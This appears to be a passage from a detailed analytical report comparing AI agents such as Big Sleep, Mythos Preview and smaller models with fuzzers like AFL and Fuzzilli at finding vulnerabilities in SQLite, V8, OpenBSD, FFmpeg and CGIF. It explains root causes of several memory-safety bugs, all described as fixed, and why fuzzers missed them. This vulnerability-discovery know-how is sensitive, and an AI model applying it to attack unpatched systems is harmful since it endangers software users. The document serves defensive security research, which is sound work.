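In June 2024, Google's Project Zero team, which looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, introduced Naptime, a framework that gives a language model some of a human researcher's tools. Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In the SQLite experiment, the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is now obsolete. It could browse the source code and run SQLite in a debugger, which can pause a program at a chosen line for inspection.

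The team gave the agent a recent change to SQLite and the developers' description of it, then asked it to find related problems in the current code. Researchers call this variant analysis. A programmer who makes a mistake in one place has often made a similar one elsewhere, and Project Zero kept seeing attackers exploit variants of bugs that developers had already fixed. The team also thought this task suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because a known change gave them a definite starting theory.

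The agent therefore had some help, and people had also removed trivial changes from the list by hand. But the help was less specific than Heelan's help to o3, because nobody named a type of bug or selected the functions to read. In the successful run, the starting change was large and only loosely related to the bug the agent found.

### An unhandled −1

SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero and uses −1 for the row's own identifier, so any code that handles column numbers has to allow for −1. One function, in an extension that generates series of numbers, failed to do this. It subtracted one from the column number and used the result as a position in an array of seven elements. When the column number was −1, the position was −2, and the function wrote to memory before the start of the array.

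This is a stack buffer underflow. The stack is the memory where a running function keeps its local variables, and an underflow is a write before the start of an array. In the release version that Project Zero tested, the write changed part of a pointer that the function used moments later, which probably made the bug exploitable.

A few lines above the faulty write, SQLite's developers had placed an assertion that the position must be between 0 and 2. Release versions leave this check out, but the agent's copy included it. Any query that sent −1 to that line would stop the program at once, with a message showing which assumption had failed. This gave the agent a more sensitive oracle than an ordinary crash. In Luo and colleagues' Code-Augur, a model writes assertions of this kind, rather than the developers.

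### How the agent reached the bug

The starting change altered how SQLite handles search conditions on virtual tables, whose contents come from program code instead of stored data. After reading it, the agent suspected two functions that prepare such conditions. It tried to check them by adapting the developers' test for the change, but the test needed an extension that its copy of SQLite lacked. The agent then searched the source for virtual tables it could use, picked the series generator, and wrote a query intended to exercise one of the suspected functions, but the program failed in the series generator.

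Project Zero notes that the agent had been quite vague about what it was trying to trigger. Its explanation was much better after the crash, when it traced the failure to the −1 and wrote a summary almost ready to send to the developers.

The agent found the right part of SQLite by reading the code, then exposed the bug by running the program. If it had been unable to run SQLite, it might well have stopped at its first suspicion and named the wrong functions. The case is therefore poor evidence that Gemini 1.5 Pro could have found the bug in single-pass review.

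The model also used what it had learned in training. It often went straight to the series generator without looking up which virtual tables existed, and the team said the agent seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did. SQLite is open source and very popular, so the training data probably contained a lot of text about it. The agent could be much weaker on a company's private code.

Project Zero reported the bug in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Project Zero believes this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software. Team Atlanta had found another SQLite bug earlier that year, but it was a null-pointer dereference, which usually only crashes the program. Project Zero describes one successful run but doesn't say how many attempts it made,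 so we can't calculate a success rate to compare with o3's 8 in 100.

### Why SQLite's fuzzers missed it

SQLite was already heavily fuzzed and the query that triggers the bug is short, so Project Zero investigated why fuzzing had missed it. The main reason was configuration. OSS-Fuzz's harness compiled SQLite without the series extension, so it did not test the faulty function. Another harness included the function, but in an older version without the bug. SQLite's developers also offered a configuration for fuzzing the same command-line program that the agent used. This configuration could have reached the bug, but it does not seem to be widely used.

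The first two harnesses could not have found the bug however long they ran, so their failure is not evidence of how well a fuzzer searches. SQLite's long history of fuzzing is not evidence either, because the bug was in new code that had not yet been released. A developer could have noticed the gap without AI by comparing the harness with the list of SQLite's extensions.

SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* covers the team's later attempt to find the bug by fuzzing and its doubts about its own result. The article doesn't mention the harnesses, so readers could easily conclude that the existing fuzzers had searched the faulty code and missed the bug.

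### The rerun with AFL

Project Zero tried to rediscover the bug with AFL. The researchers followed SQLite's own fuzzing instructions and used the command-line program, which includes the extension. They checked that the seeds contained the two keywords a query needs to trigger the bug. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours.

They then made the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, a list of words that the fuzzer can insert whole instead of assembling letter by letter. Even then, AFL seemed able to find the bug quickly only if it started from a query very close to the one that causes the crash.

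Coverage did not guide AFL toward the bug because the special value does not lead to new code. In the part of the function that Project Zero published, −1 takes the same branches as a valid column number, and only the position of the final write differs. Once AFL has tried a query with an ordinary column, a query one word away from triggering the bug covers no new code, just as an input one byte away from passing the four-byte comparison covers none.

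AFL was also a weak baseline, as the team acknowledged. It edits inputs without regard to SQL's grammar, so most of its queries contain syntax errors, and SQLite rejects them before they reach the query planner. The team thought a fuzzer written for the target would likely be "at least as effective" as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities, and called its own results highly experimental.

The length of the run matters too. 150 CPU-hours is about six days on one processor core, or less than five hours on a server with 32 cores. If AFL needs $m$ CPU-hours on average to find the bug, and its chance of success is the same in every hour, the probability that it finds nothing in 150 hours is

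$$e^{-150/m}.$$

For $m = 50$ this probability is about 5%, and for $m = 150$ it is 37%. The failed run is therefore good evidence only that AFL would need more than about 50 CPU-hours on average. A large fuzzing service could use many times that on one project. However, the calculation favors AFL, because a fuzzer that has stopped reaching new code may never reach any more.

Project Zero also suggested that AFL had reached "a natural saturation point" on SQLite, after its author, Michal Zalewski, used it to find many bugs there in 2015. That fits Böhme's finding that each further bug takes exponentially more fuzzing to find. But saturation applies to old code, where fuzzers have already found the easy bugs, so it cannot explain why fuzzing missed a bug in a function that had only just changed.

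The team chose the test bug after the agent had found it, so the experiment could only show that AFL was worse than the agent or equal to it. A fair comparison would also test the agent on bugs that a fuzzer had found.

### Fuzzilli, a fuzzer for JavaScript engines

V8 is a much harder test than SQLite, because Google fuzzes it with a tool written for JavaScript engines. V8 runs the JavaScript on web pages, as well as WebAssembly, a compact low-level format that other programming languages can compile to. Any website can send it a program to run, so an attacker who knows of a vulnerability only has to get someone to open a page.

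V8 is fast because it translates frequently used code into machine instructions while the program is running. *Agentic Fuzzing* describes how V8 moves code between an interpreter and several compilers to do this. According to the V8 team, most of V8's vulnerabilities begin as logic bugs, which an attacker can turn into memory corruption. For example, a compiler might wrongly infer that a number can never be negative and leave out a check that depends on it. A fuzzer can't detect this mistake until it tries an input that the missing check would have caught.

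Fuzzing such an engine by flipping bits in JavaScript text would fail for the same reason as AFL's SQL queries. A fuzzer can instead generate programs from a grammar. Ivan Fratric of Project Zero found over 40 vulnerabilities in WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, with a grammar-based fuzzer called Domato. But for modern JavaScript engines, Fratric (2021) considers it more effective to alter existing programs, using coverage as a guide, and cites the work of Samuel Groß, who wrote Fuzzilli.

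*FUZZILLI* (Groß, Koch and colleagues, 2023) presents a fuzzer that looks for vulnerabilities in just-in-time compilers, which compile code while a program runs. Fuzzilli edits programs in its own intermediate language, then translates them into JavaScript. In a small example from *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing* (Smith, 2023), one instruction creates an array, another loads the number 1, and a third calls a method on the array with that number. Each result goes into a numbered variable. Fuzzilli can change the number, or make an instruction use a different variable, and the program will still be well-formed. *Using Historical Information for Fuzzing JavaScript Engines* (2025) describes Fuzzilli as the state of the art and the inputs it generates as valid in both syntax and meaning.

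Fuzzilli uses coverage in the same way as AFL, which makes it the kind of fuzzer that the Big Sleep team expected in 2024 to do at least as well as its agent, although on a different target.

### Two systems on the same code changes

Big Sleep was also no longer experimental. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) dates its first successes in V8 and in Chrome's graphics code to 2025. In April 2026, Google began running it automatically on V8. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* quotes Google as saying that Big Sleep and CodeMender, an agent that writes security fixes, check all of Chrome's code changes every 24 hours. In May 2026, the two tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. That total covers both tools and all of Chrome, and does not include an estimate of how many vulnerabilities fuzzers would have caught.

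The comparison with Fuzzilli comes from Groß and covers V8 only. Both systems look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines, the first of which usually pick up a change within a few hours. Big Sleep reviews code once a day. ClusterFuzz does basic sorting of both systems' results and files reports in Chrome's bug tracker. Because Big Sleep can run V8, this comparison is between fuzzing and agentic review.

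Groß wrote Fuzzilli, and his employer makes both systems, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he publishes the tracker searches behind his raw counts and explains each later step well enough for readers to see how it affects the result.

### Three counts and three different pictures

Groß counted the reports that each system filed from April to September 2026.

| Reports, April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
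|---|---:|---:|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed, excluding duplicates and intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep is well ahead on the first count. But the total includes every kind of bug, and in its early months Big Sleep reported many problems with V8's configuration and with how its parts fit together. One report was that a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not work properly yet. Groß considers these reports legitimate but of little consequence for security. They also reflect a difference in method, because a model can find settings that contradict their descriptions, while a fuzzer reports only what its oracle detects.

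Counting only reports labelled as vulnerabilities leaves 95 of Big Sleep's 441 and 178 of Fuzzilli's 316, which puts Fuzzilli ahead by almost two to one. This count is also misleading, because it still includes duplicates and reports of behaviour that V8's developers intended.

The tracker's status labels are not enough to filter out duplicates, because a duplicate report can close without anyone marking it as one. On 11 May, ClusterFuzz filed a report from Fuzzilli and assigned it to an engineer. Later that day, before any developer had acted on the report, ClusterFuzz closed it because the test program no longer caused a failure. Groß thinks this was most likely a second report of a bug that someone had just fixed. ClusterFuzz recognizes duplicates by comparing where in the program the crash happened, and these two crashes looked slightly different.

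Groß therefore counted only what he calls actionable reports, which nobody had marked as duplicates or intended behaviour and which at least one code fix referred to. That left 37 vulnerabilities for Fuzzilli, a reduction of 79%, and 45 for Big Sleep, a reduction of 53%. Much of the difference between these reductions probably comes from the fuzzer's repeated reports of the same bug.

Groß calls the result roughly a tie with a small advantage for Big Sleep, and the numbers support no stronger conclusion. If both systems found vulnerabilities at the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce a gap of eight or more about 40% of the time. The period also begins with Big Sleep's first month of automatic operation, and a new method often finds more at the start than later.

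The final count covers reports that led to a fix, which differs slightly from the number of bugs detected. If a developer notices a mistake independently and corrects it without mentioning Fuzzilli's report, that report isn't counted. The same applies to Big Sleep, but the count may leave out more of Fuzzilli's detections because Fuzzilli files so many similar reports.

About 12% of Fuzzilli's reports and 10% of Big Sleep's ended up in the final count, so the two tools produced a similar number of reports for each vulnerability fixed. The reports may still have taken developers different amounts of effort. A Fuzzilli duplicate may close automatically, as the one in May did, but someone has to read a report about a faulty setting and decide whether it matters.

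### No figure for the cost of a bug

Groß does not give a cost per vulnerability for either system. Google has put some effort into making ClusterFuzz more efficient but has not done so for Big Sleep, and it has not tuned either to find bugs as cheaply as possible. A cost figure from these six months would therefore reflect Google's engineering priorities more than the methods themselves.

The table thus shows a tie between two systems whose budgets are unknown. Big Sleep might have used far more computing power than Fuzzilli, or far less. Unlike studies that give agents and fuzzers equal budgets, Google's comparison shows only what each system found as Google ran it.

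### How much the findings overlap

The totals are so close that it matters more whether the two systems found the same vulnerabilities. Groß estimates the overlap at 25% from bug tracker records and at about 60% from dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023.

Groß warns that the tracker method tends to underestimate the overlap. The way the systems operate suggests two reasons. If Fuzzilli reports a bug in the afternoon and a developer fixes it that evening, the bug is gone by the time Big Sleep reviews the day's changes. The tracker then shows the bug as found only by Fuzzilli, although Big Sleep might have found it a few hours later. Both systems may also report the same bug with test programs that crash in different places. If nobody connects the two reports, the tracker does not show that both systems found it.

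The experiments tested the theoretical overlap, meaning the vulnerabilities both systems can find, whether or not both reported them at the time. The result therefore does not depend on which system found a bug first. This also makes the 60% figure less useful for predicting daily operation, because a system that can find a bug may not find it before the software reaches users.

The table below applies the two percentages to the 37 and 45 vulnerabilities to show the practical difference. It assumes that "overlap" means the fraction of all distinct vulnerabilities that are in both sets. The second row is only an illustration, since the 60% comes from a different set of bugs.

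| Assumed overlap | Both systems | Fuzzilli only | Big Sleep only | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 16 | 21 | 29 | 66 |
| 60% | 31 | 6 | 14 | 51 |

Without Fuzzilli, Google would have missed 21 of 66 vulnerabilities in the first case and 6 of 51 in the second. Without Big Sleep, it would have missed 29 and 14, respectively. Even with the higher overlap, dropping the fuzzer would have meant missing about one vulnerability in eight. This supports Groß's advice to use both, though a smaller company that can afford only one would want to know the costs he leaves out.

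The overlap also affects how many vulnerabilities both systems may have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, returning it to the water, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If two searches are independent, find $n_1$ and $n_2$ bugs, and have $m$ in common, the same reasoning gives an estimated total of

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

With 16 shared bugs, the estimate is 37 × 45 / 16, or about 104 vulnerabilities, of which 38 would be undiscovered. With 31 shared bugs, the estimate falls to about 54, of which three would be undiscovered.

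Neither estimate is reliable. Developers fix a bug once one system has found it, so the other system can no longer find it. This lowers the overlap in the tracker and makes the estimated total too high. But some bugs are probably easy for both systems to find, which raises the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The gap between 38 and three shows that the published figures are of little use for estimating how many bugs remain in V8.

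### A relative of a Big Sleep bug

A separate study, *Agentic Fuzzing*, gives one example of a V8 vulnerability that remained after Big Sleep had found a closely related one. The study's system, AFuzz, starts from a past bug, much as Big Sleep started from changes to SQLite. A model agent works out the cause of the old bug, proposes other places where the same cause could do harm, and writes and runs test programs. Despite its name, AFuzz is agentic review in the sense used here, because the model, rather than coverage feedback, directs the search.

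One of the past bugs was a vulnerability that Big Sleep had found in Maglev, one of V8's compilers. Maglev stored a count in a 16-bit field, which can hold numbers only up to 65,535. A larger count lost its upper bits, so later steps used a number that was too small. Starting from this bug, AFuzz found the same mistake in Turboshaft, another part of V8's compiler system. In both places the developers had written a check that would have caught the error, but as in SQLite, it ran only in debug versions.

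The two bugs have a similar cause but share very little code. A JavaScript program triggers the first and a WebAssembly program triggers the second, so a fuzzer that makes small edits to the JavaScript program is very unlikely to find the second bug. A static analysis rule written for Maglev's code would not match Turboshaft's either. The agent could connect the two bugs because it worked from a description of the cause.

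The case's implications for Big Sleep are less clear, because Google has not published the system's design and there is no evidence that Big Sleep examined the relevant part of Turboshaft. It may have examined the code and missed the bug, or it may never have examined the code. Either way, the developers fixed one instance of a mistake while another remained in the same engine, which variant analysis is supposed to prevent.

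AFuzz ran on V8 for about a month and found 37 distinct bugs. Only four earned rewards as vulnerabilities, $35,000 in total, so here too most of the bugs mattered little for security. The researchers could afford to process only about 750 of the 3,146 past bugs they had collected, and they list the high running cost as one of the method's open problems.

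## Bugs that survived years of fuzzing: OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Google published no cost per bug for Big Sleep, but Anthropic published costs for a similar search that it ran in early 2026 with its Mythos Preview model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up and some of the bugs the model found, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so most outsiders who wanted to test Anthropic's claims had to use other models.

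### One agent per file

The Mythos runs used agentic review. In each run, an agent worked in an isolated environment with a project's source code and a runnable copy of the program, adding debugging output when that helped. At the end, it either reported a bug with a proof of concept or said it had found nothing.

To keep hundreds of agents from reporting the same bug, the team assigned each one a different file. A model first scored every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5. The agents started with the highest-scoring files. This ranking replaces Heelan's manual selection of code for o3, and it gives the model fewer hints because nobody names a type of bug. It can also cause missed bugs, since a file scored too low may never get an agent.

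A final agent read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important. This removed reports that were correct but trivial. People then checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to developers. They had checked 198 by the time of publication.

### Two harmless errors in OpenBSD

TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers every byte so that the receiver can report what has arrived. An extension called selective acknowledgement (SACK) lets a receiver report, for example, that it has bytes 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so the sender resends only 11 to 14. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998 and keeps a list of the missing ranges.

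When a new acknowledgement arrived, OpenBSD checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. This was normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The code that adds a new gap to the end of the list had another error. It attached the new gap to the last existing one without checking that one existed. If the same acknowledgement had just deleted the only gap, the kernel would write through a null pointer and crash. This error also seemed harmless, because the crash looked impossible. The range had to start at or before the gap to delete it, but after every byte acknowledged so far to add a new one.

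Integer overflow allowed this seemingly impossible case to occur. Sequence numbers have 32 bits and return to zero after about 4.3 billion, so the kernel can't compare two of them by checking which is larger. Instead, it subtracts one from the other and checks whether the result, read as a signed number, is negative. This works as long as the two numbers are less than half the range apart.

A version with only 16 sequence numbers shows what goes wrong. Differences then run from −8 to 7, and a result of 8 wraps around to −8. Suppose the gap starts at 2 and the highest acknowledged byte is 3. If a range starts at 10, the kernel calculates

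$$10 - 2 = 8 \rightarrow -8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3 - 10 = -7.$$

Both results are negative, so the kernel treats 10 as coming before 2 and also after 3. It deletes the gap, tries to add a new one, and crashes. Only 10 and 11 of the 16 possible starting points have this effect. A check on the start of the range would have rejected both.

OpenBSD (2026) fixed the bug in March with two added checks, one for each error. A comment in the old code described the pointer as "not NULL" (not empty). A reviewer who relied on that comment, as a model relies on the guard in Little CMS, would have approved the code.

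The bug crashes the kernel, so it is easy to detect once triggered. Ordinary traffic runs both the lines that delete a gap and the lines that add one, so a coverage report would show both as covered. To trigger the bug, a fuzzer needs a single packet that does both, and coverage doesn't show whether it is getting closer. Substituting boundary values doesn't help much, because the dangerous value depends on the connection's numbering, which starts at a random point.

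The extent of earlier fuzzing is less clear. Carlini and colleagues give no fuzzing record for this code, so the bug's age is mainly evidence that human reviewers missed it. Some reviewers had looked closely, since Check Point Research had reported a different flaw in the same function. Age alone is also a poor measure of how hard a bug is to find. In October 2026, Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt* (2026), a blog about AI-assisted vulnerability research, announced a 37-year-old bug in the OpenBSD kernel.

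The bug's practical importance was modest. An attacker could use it to crash a machine remotely but not to take it over. Plura notes in *OpenBSD 7.9* that the developers classified the patch as a reliability fix, and thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice.

### A slice number with two meanings in FFmpeg

In both the FFmpeg bug and the one that Big Sleep found in V8's Maglev compiler, a count grew too large for a 16-bit field. H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into slices and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes has to check whether the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice, using a table that stores a slice number for every position.

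Each entry in the table has 16 bits, enough for the numbers 0 to 65,535. The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit. FFmpeg also reserves 65,535 to mean that no slice owns the position yet. Normal video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. But if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is numbered 65,535. Because this matches the reserved value, FFmpeg treats a block that doesn't exist as a neighbour and writes outside the memory set aside for the picture.

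The reserved value dates from 2003, and a reorganization of the code in 2010 made it dangerous. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the bug critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be hard to exploit.

The comparison gives the right answer for every slice number except one, so running it is not enough to expose the bug. AddressSanitizer would report the invalid write only in a run where the counter reaches that number. Coverage feedback does not guide a fuzzer toward such a run. AFL's highest range for counting jumps starts at 128, so an input with 200 slices looks much like one with 60,000, and the extra slices do not lead AFL to keep the larger input. AFL also favors small files because they run faster, but a frame with 65,536 slices needs a large one.

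### The five million test runs

News reports about this bug often said that automated tools had exercised the faulty code five million times. PiunikaWeb (2026) applied the figure to the faulty line, and VentureBeat (2026) applied it to the "code path", which is a broader claim. Both attribute it to Anthropic, and it comes from a single sentence in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its programme for giving defenders early access to the model. The announcement doesn't specify the line, the tools or the period, and Carlini and colleagues don't repeat the figure in their account of the bug.

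The figure of five million executions may well be right, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because coverage tools normally count each time a line runs, and one test file can run the same line thousands of times. If the line is the comparison of slice numbers and runs about once per block, five million executions would correspond to about 600 high-definition frames (120 × 68 = 8,160 blocks each), or 20 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. If Anthropic was counting separate test files, the number would represent far more testing. Even then, if every file had only a few slices, all five million would have tested the same harmless case.

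### Full coverage and the CGIF bug

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe a clearer example in a February 2026 post, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. That model worked in a virtual machine with debuggers and fuzzers, so it too could run the code. One of the bugs it found was in CGIF, a library for GIF images.

GIF files use a compression method called LZW, which builds a dictionary of earlier sequences and replaces repeats with short codes. CGIF was written on the assumption that the compressed data would always be smaller than the original, which is almost always true. But the dictionary has a fixed size, and when it is full, LZW inserts a special code that clears it. An image that keeps filling the dictionary without saving much space can therefore compress to more data than the original, and the excess overflows CGIF's buffer.

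According to the post, even tests that executed every line and branch of CGIF could miss this bug. They could fill the dictionary and clear it while the output still fitted in the buffer. The overflow depends on the combined effect of the whole sequence of operations, which line and branch coverage don't measure.

The same post describes two other searches in which the agent tried fuzzing and then manual analysis, and found nothing with either. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, it then found a bug by reading the history of past changes and looking for places that lacked an earlier fix. Big Sleep used the same method, called variant analysis, on SQLite. In OpenSC, which handles smart cards, the agent found a bug by searching for risky text-copying functions. Existing fuzzers had rarely executed the faulty line because many conditions had to hold first. Better coverage might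 have solved that problem, but not the one in CGIF.

### The price of a thousand runs

Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, or under $20 per run. The runs uncovered the SACK bug and yielded several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several other important vulnerabilities, three of which FFmpeg had fixed by version 8.1.

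The run that found the SACK bug cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. If a run costs $c$ on average and finds the bug with probability $p$, the expected cost of finding it is

$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

At $20 per run and one success in a thousand runs, finding the bug costs $20,000. It would cost $50 only if the team already knew which file contained the bug and every run on that file succeeded.

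A single success also leaves $p$ very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about one in 40,000 to one in 180, which puts the expected cost between $3,600 and $800,000. This interval assumes that every run had the same chance of success, but the runs covered different files. The success rate of runs on the file containing the bug would be more useful, but Anthropic has not published it.

However, the $20,000 covered several dozen findings, of which the SACK bug was the most serious. If there were about 40, the average cost was around $500 per finding. Neither figure includes the cost of the time people spent checking the reports.

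### Crashes at 7,000 entry points

Individual bugs show what a model can find but not how often it succeeds. Anthropic measures the success rate on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, all of which fuzzers had already tested. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points and has to make the program crash. In the two mildest of five severity categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes (just under 4% of entry points), while Mythos Preview caused 595 (8.5%).

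These are counts of crashes, some of which may not be vulnerabilities. Several entry points may also lead to the same bug, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bugs were new. The test didn't include a fuzzer, so it compares models only with each other.

The comparison also gives each model the same number of runs rather than the same budget. After an initial period of free credits, Anthropic planned to charge five times as much per token for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6. If both used the same number of tokens, Opus produced about twice as many crashes per dollar. Five Opus runs wouldn't necessarily beat one Mythos run, though, because repeated runs at the same entry point often find the same crash or fail in the same way.

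### The OpenBSD bug with cheaper models

Niels Provos, who committed the faulty SACK code to OpenBSD in November 1998, was also one of the first to reproduce the discovery of the bug. His *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (April 2026) describes a workflow in which one agent keeps a journal of the investigation and decides which specialized agent to use next. He ran an early version on the old code. The environment could not run OpenBSD, so Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper and publicly available model, found the bug only by reading the code.

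To confirm the bug, Opus 4.6 wrote a small fuzzer for that one function, with some manual steering from Provos. The fuzzer searched the input space in seconds and found that two of the 4.3 billion possible sequence numbers trigger the bug, just as two of the 16 starting points fail in the toy version. Opus then reproduced the crash on a running copy of OpenBSD.

A fuzzer can find this bug very quickly once someone has isolated the function and knows which number to vary. Finding it by testing the whole system is much harder. At 10,000 packets a second, a fuzzer choosing numbers at random would need an average of two and a half days to hit one of the two values, and the connection would have to be in the right state each time. Reading the code helped mainly by showing where a narrow search was worthwhile.

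Provos concludes that discovery depends more on organizing the work than on having the most advanced model. His OpenBSD test supports this only weakly, because he knew where the bug was. He also reports that later versions of the workflow found previously unknown bugs in four widely used projects, including an 18-year-old flaw found with GLM 5.1, a model whose weights anyone can download. These discoveries are better evidence, although he didn't name the projects because their developers were still working on fixes. He says one investigation costs about $30 with Sonnet or $150 with Opus.

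### Small models and a single function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort presents tests that gave models much less to read. AISLE, a company that sells its own AI bug finder, showed eight mostly small models the relevant function, without tools and often with hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when numbers wrap around.

Of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole OpenBSD bug, Kimi K2 explained part of it and gave a concrete example of the overflow, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. All eight detected the simpler FreeBSD bug from Semgrep's test, where the code copies data into a buffer without checking its length.

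After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE then tested both versions three times. For the six models with complete results, the figures are:

| Model | Found the bug in the faulty code | Accepted the repaired code |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
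| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A program that always answered "vulnerable" would match the last three rows, so those models' perfect scores on the faulty code are not evidence that they understood this bug. Even GPT-OSS-120b's result is only weak evidence of reliability, since three correct answers in a row are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

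False alarms matter far more in a whole codebase than in one excerpt. The FreeBSD kernel has about 7.5 million lines, or about 150,000 functions if the average function has 50 lines. A model that wrongly flags 1% of these functions will produce 1,500 false alarms, which reviewers must sort through to find the one real bug.

### From one function to a whole file

Semgrep's experiment shows how much the choice of excerpt affects the results. None of its five models fully explained the OpenBSD bug when they were given the whole file. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, with one run that gave the right function as its main finding and explained two of the bug's three parts. Opus 4.6 missed the bug in all eight runs. When Semgrep supplied only the vulnerable function, three of 40 runs explained the whole bug, and another described every part but concluded that the code was safe.

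Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports a much better result with the same model. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 found it in none. Vidoc Security named the file, and the model then divided it into sections and sent a separate agent to examine each one. The agents could open other files, but Vidoc Security doesn't mention them running the software.

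The most likely reason the result differs from Semgrep's is that some agent was always looking at the right function, without anyone having to know which one it was. Both experiments were small, and their prompts differed in other ways too. Vidoc Security doesn't report how many false alarms the other sections produced.

Neither model fully reproduced the FFmpeg bug in three attempts with the same method. Both looked at the right general area but missed the cause. Each file cost less than $30 to scan. At that price, scanning all of the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's kernel could cost up to about $1 million, which explains why Anthropic ranks files before scanning them.

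A cheaper option is to have a weak model read all the code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner that has a small model summarize each file, look for bugs in it, and then review its own findings in several rounds. The scanner can search the project for text but does not run code. AISLE used it on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, and the scans and related tests cost less than $100 in total.

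Hundreds of findings from FreeBSD passed the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and several were real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix.

The repeated reviews also made the models more cautious about reporting bugs. In AISLE's earlier test, GPT-OSS-20b had called the repaired FreeBSD code vulnerable every time. In the scanner, it judged that code safe in all three runs, but it also missed the real bug once. Fort doesn't report finding the SACK bug again, but OpenBSD had already fixed it, so a scan of the latest source could not have found it.

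### How much better Mythos Preview was

These replications can't refute Anthropic's claim. Its agents found the SACK bug before anyone knew it existed, with no hint about the file or the type of flaw, whereas the people who repeated the discovery knew about the bug and used that knowledge at least to choose the file. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an unknown bug is a fair test because the model can't have memorized the answer.

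Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 also found serious bugs almost everywhere they looked, and they urge developers to start using public models. They see Mythos Preview's largest advance in turning bugs into working attacks rather than in finding them.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie object that Anthropic presented a "highlight reel" of successes and did not publish the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. Carlini and colleagues say they had not yet encountered a false alarm in FFmpeg, because AddressSanitizer confirms each memory error. That answers the objection for reproducible memory errors, but not for logic bugs.

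In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is clearly better than earlier models at writing attacks, but that it is uncertain how much better it is at discovering bugs on a fixed budget. Companies reported many more vulnerabilities after the model's release, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so some of the increase may reflect more searching. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding bugs are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which bugs matter.

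None of these replications ran a direct test, which would give Opus 4.6 the same $20,000 budget, the same set-up and the unpatched OpenBSD source, without naming a file.

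## Equal budgets: model agents and fuzzers on the same test programs

A fair test needs programs whose bugs are known, so that experimenters can count what each system misses. The best-documented collection comes from the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source projects written in C and Java. Seven teams' systems then had about 143 hours to find and repair the vulnerabilities without human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

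Team Atlanta won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43. They also found 18 real ones that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per "competition task", which DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines as one successful submission. A submission could also be a patch or a verdict on somebody else's bug report, so $152 is not the cost per vulnerability. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct vulnerabilities, including repairs.

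### A plain fuzzer on the competition's bugs

No ordinary fuzzer took part in the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) later ran one three times on the same programs, with 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours per run. Several of these researchers had built competing systems. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted bugs: 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java.

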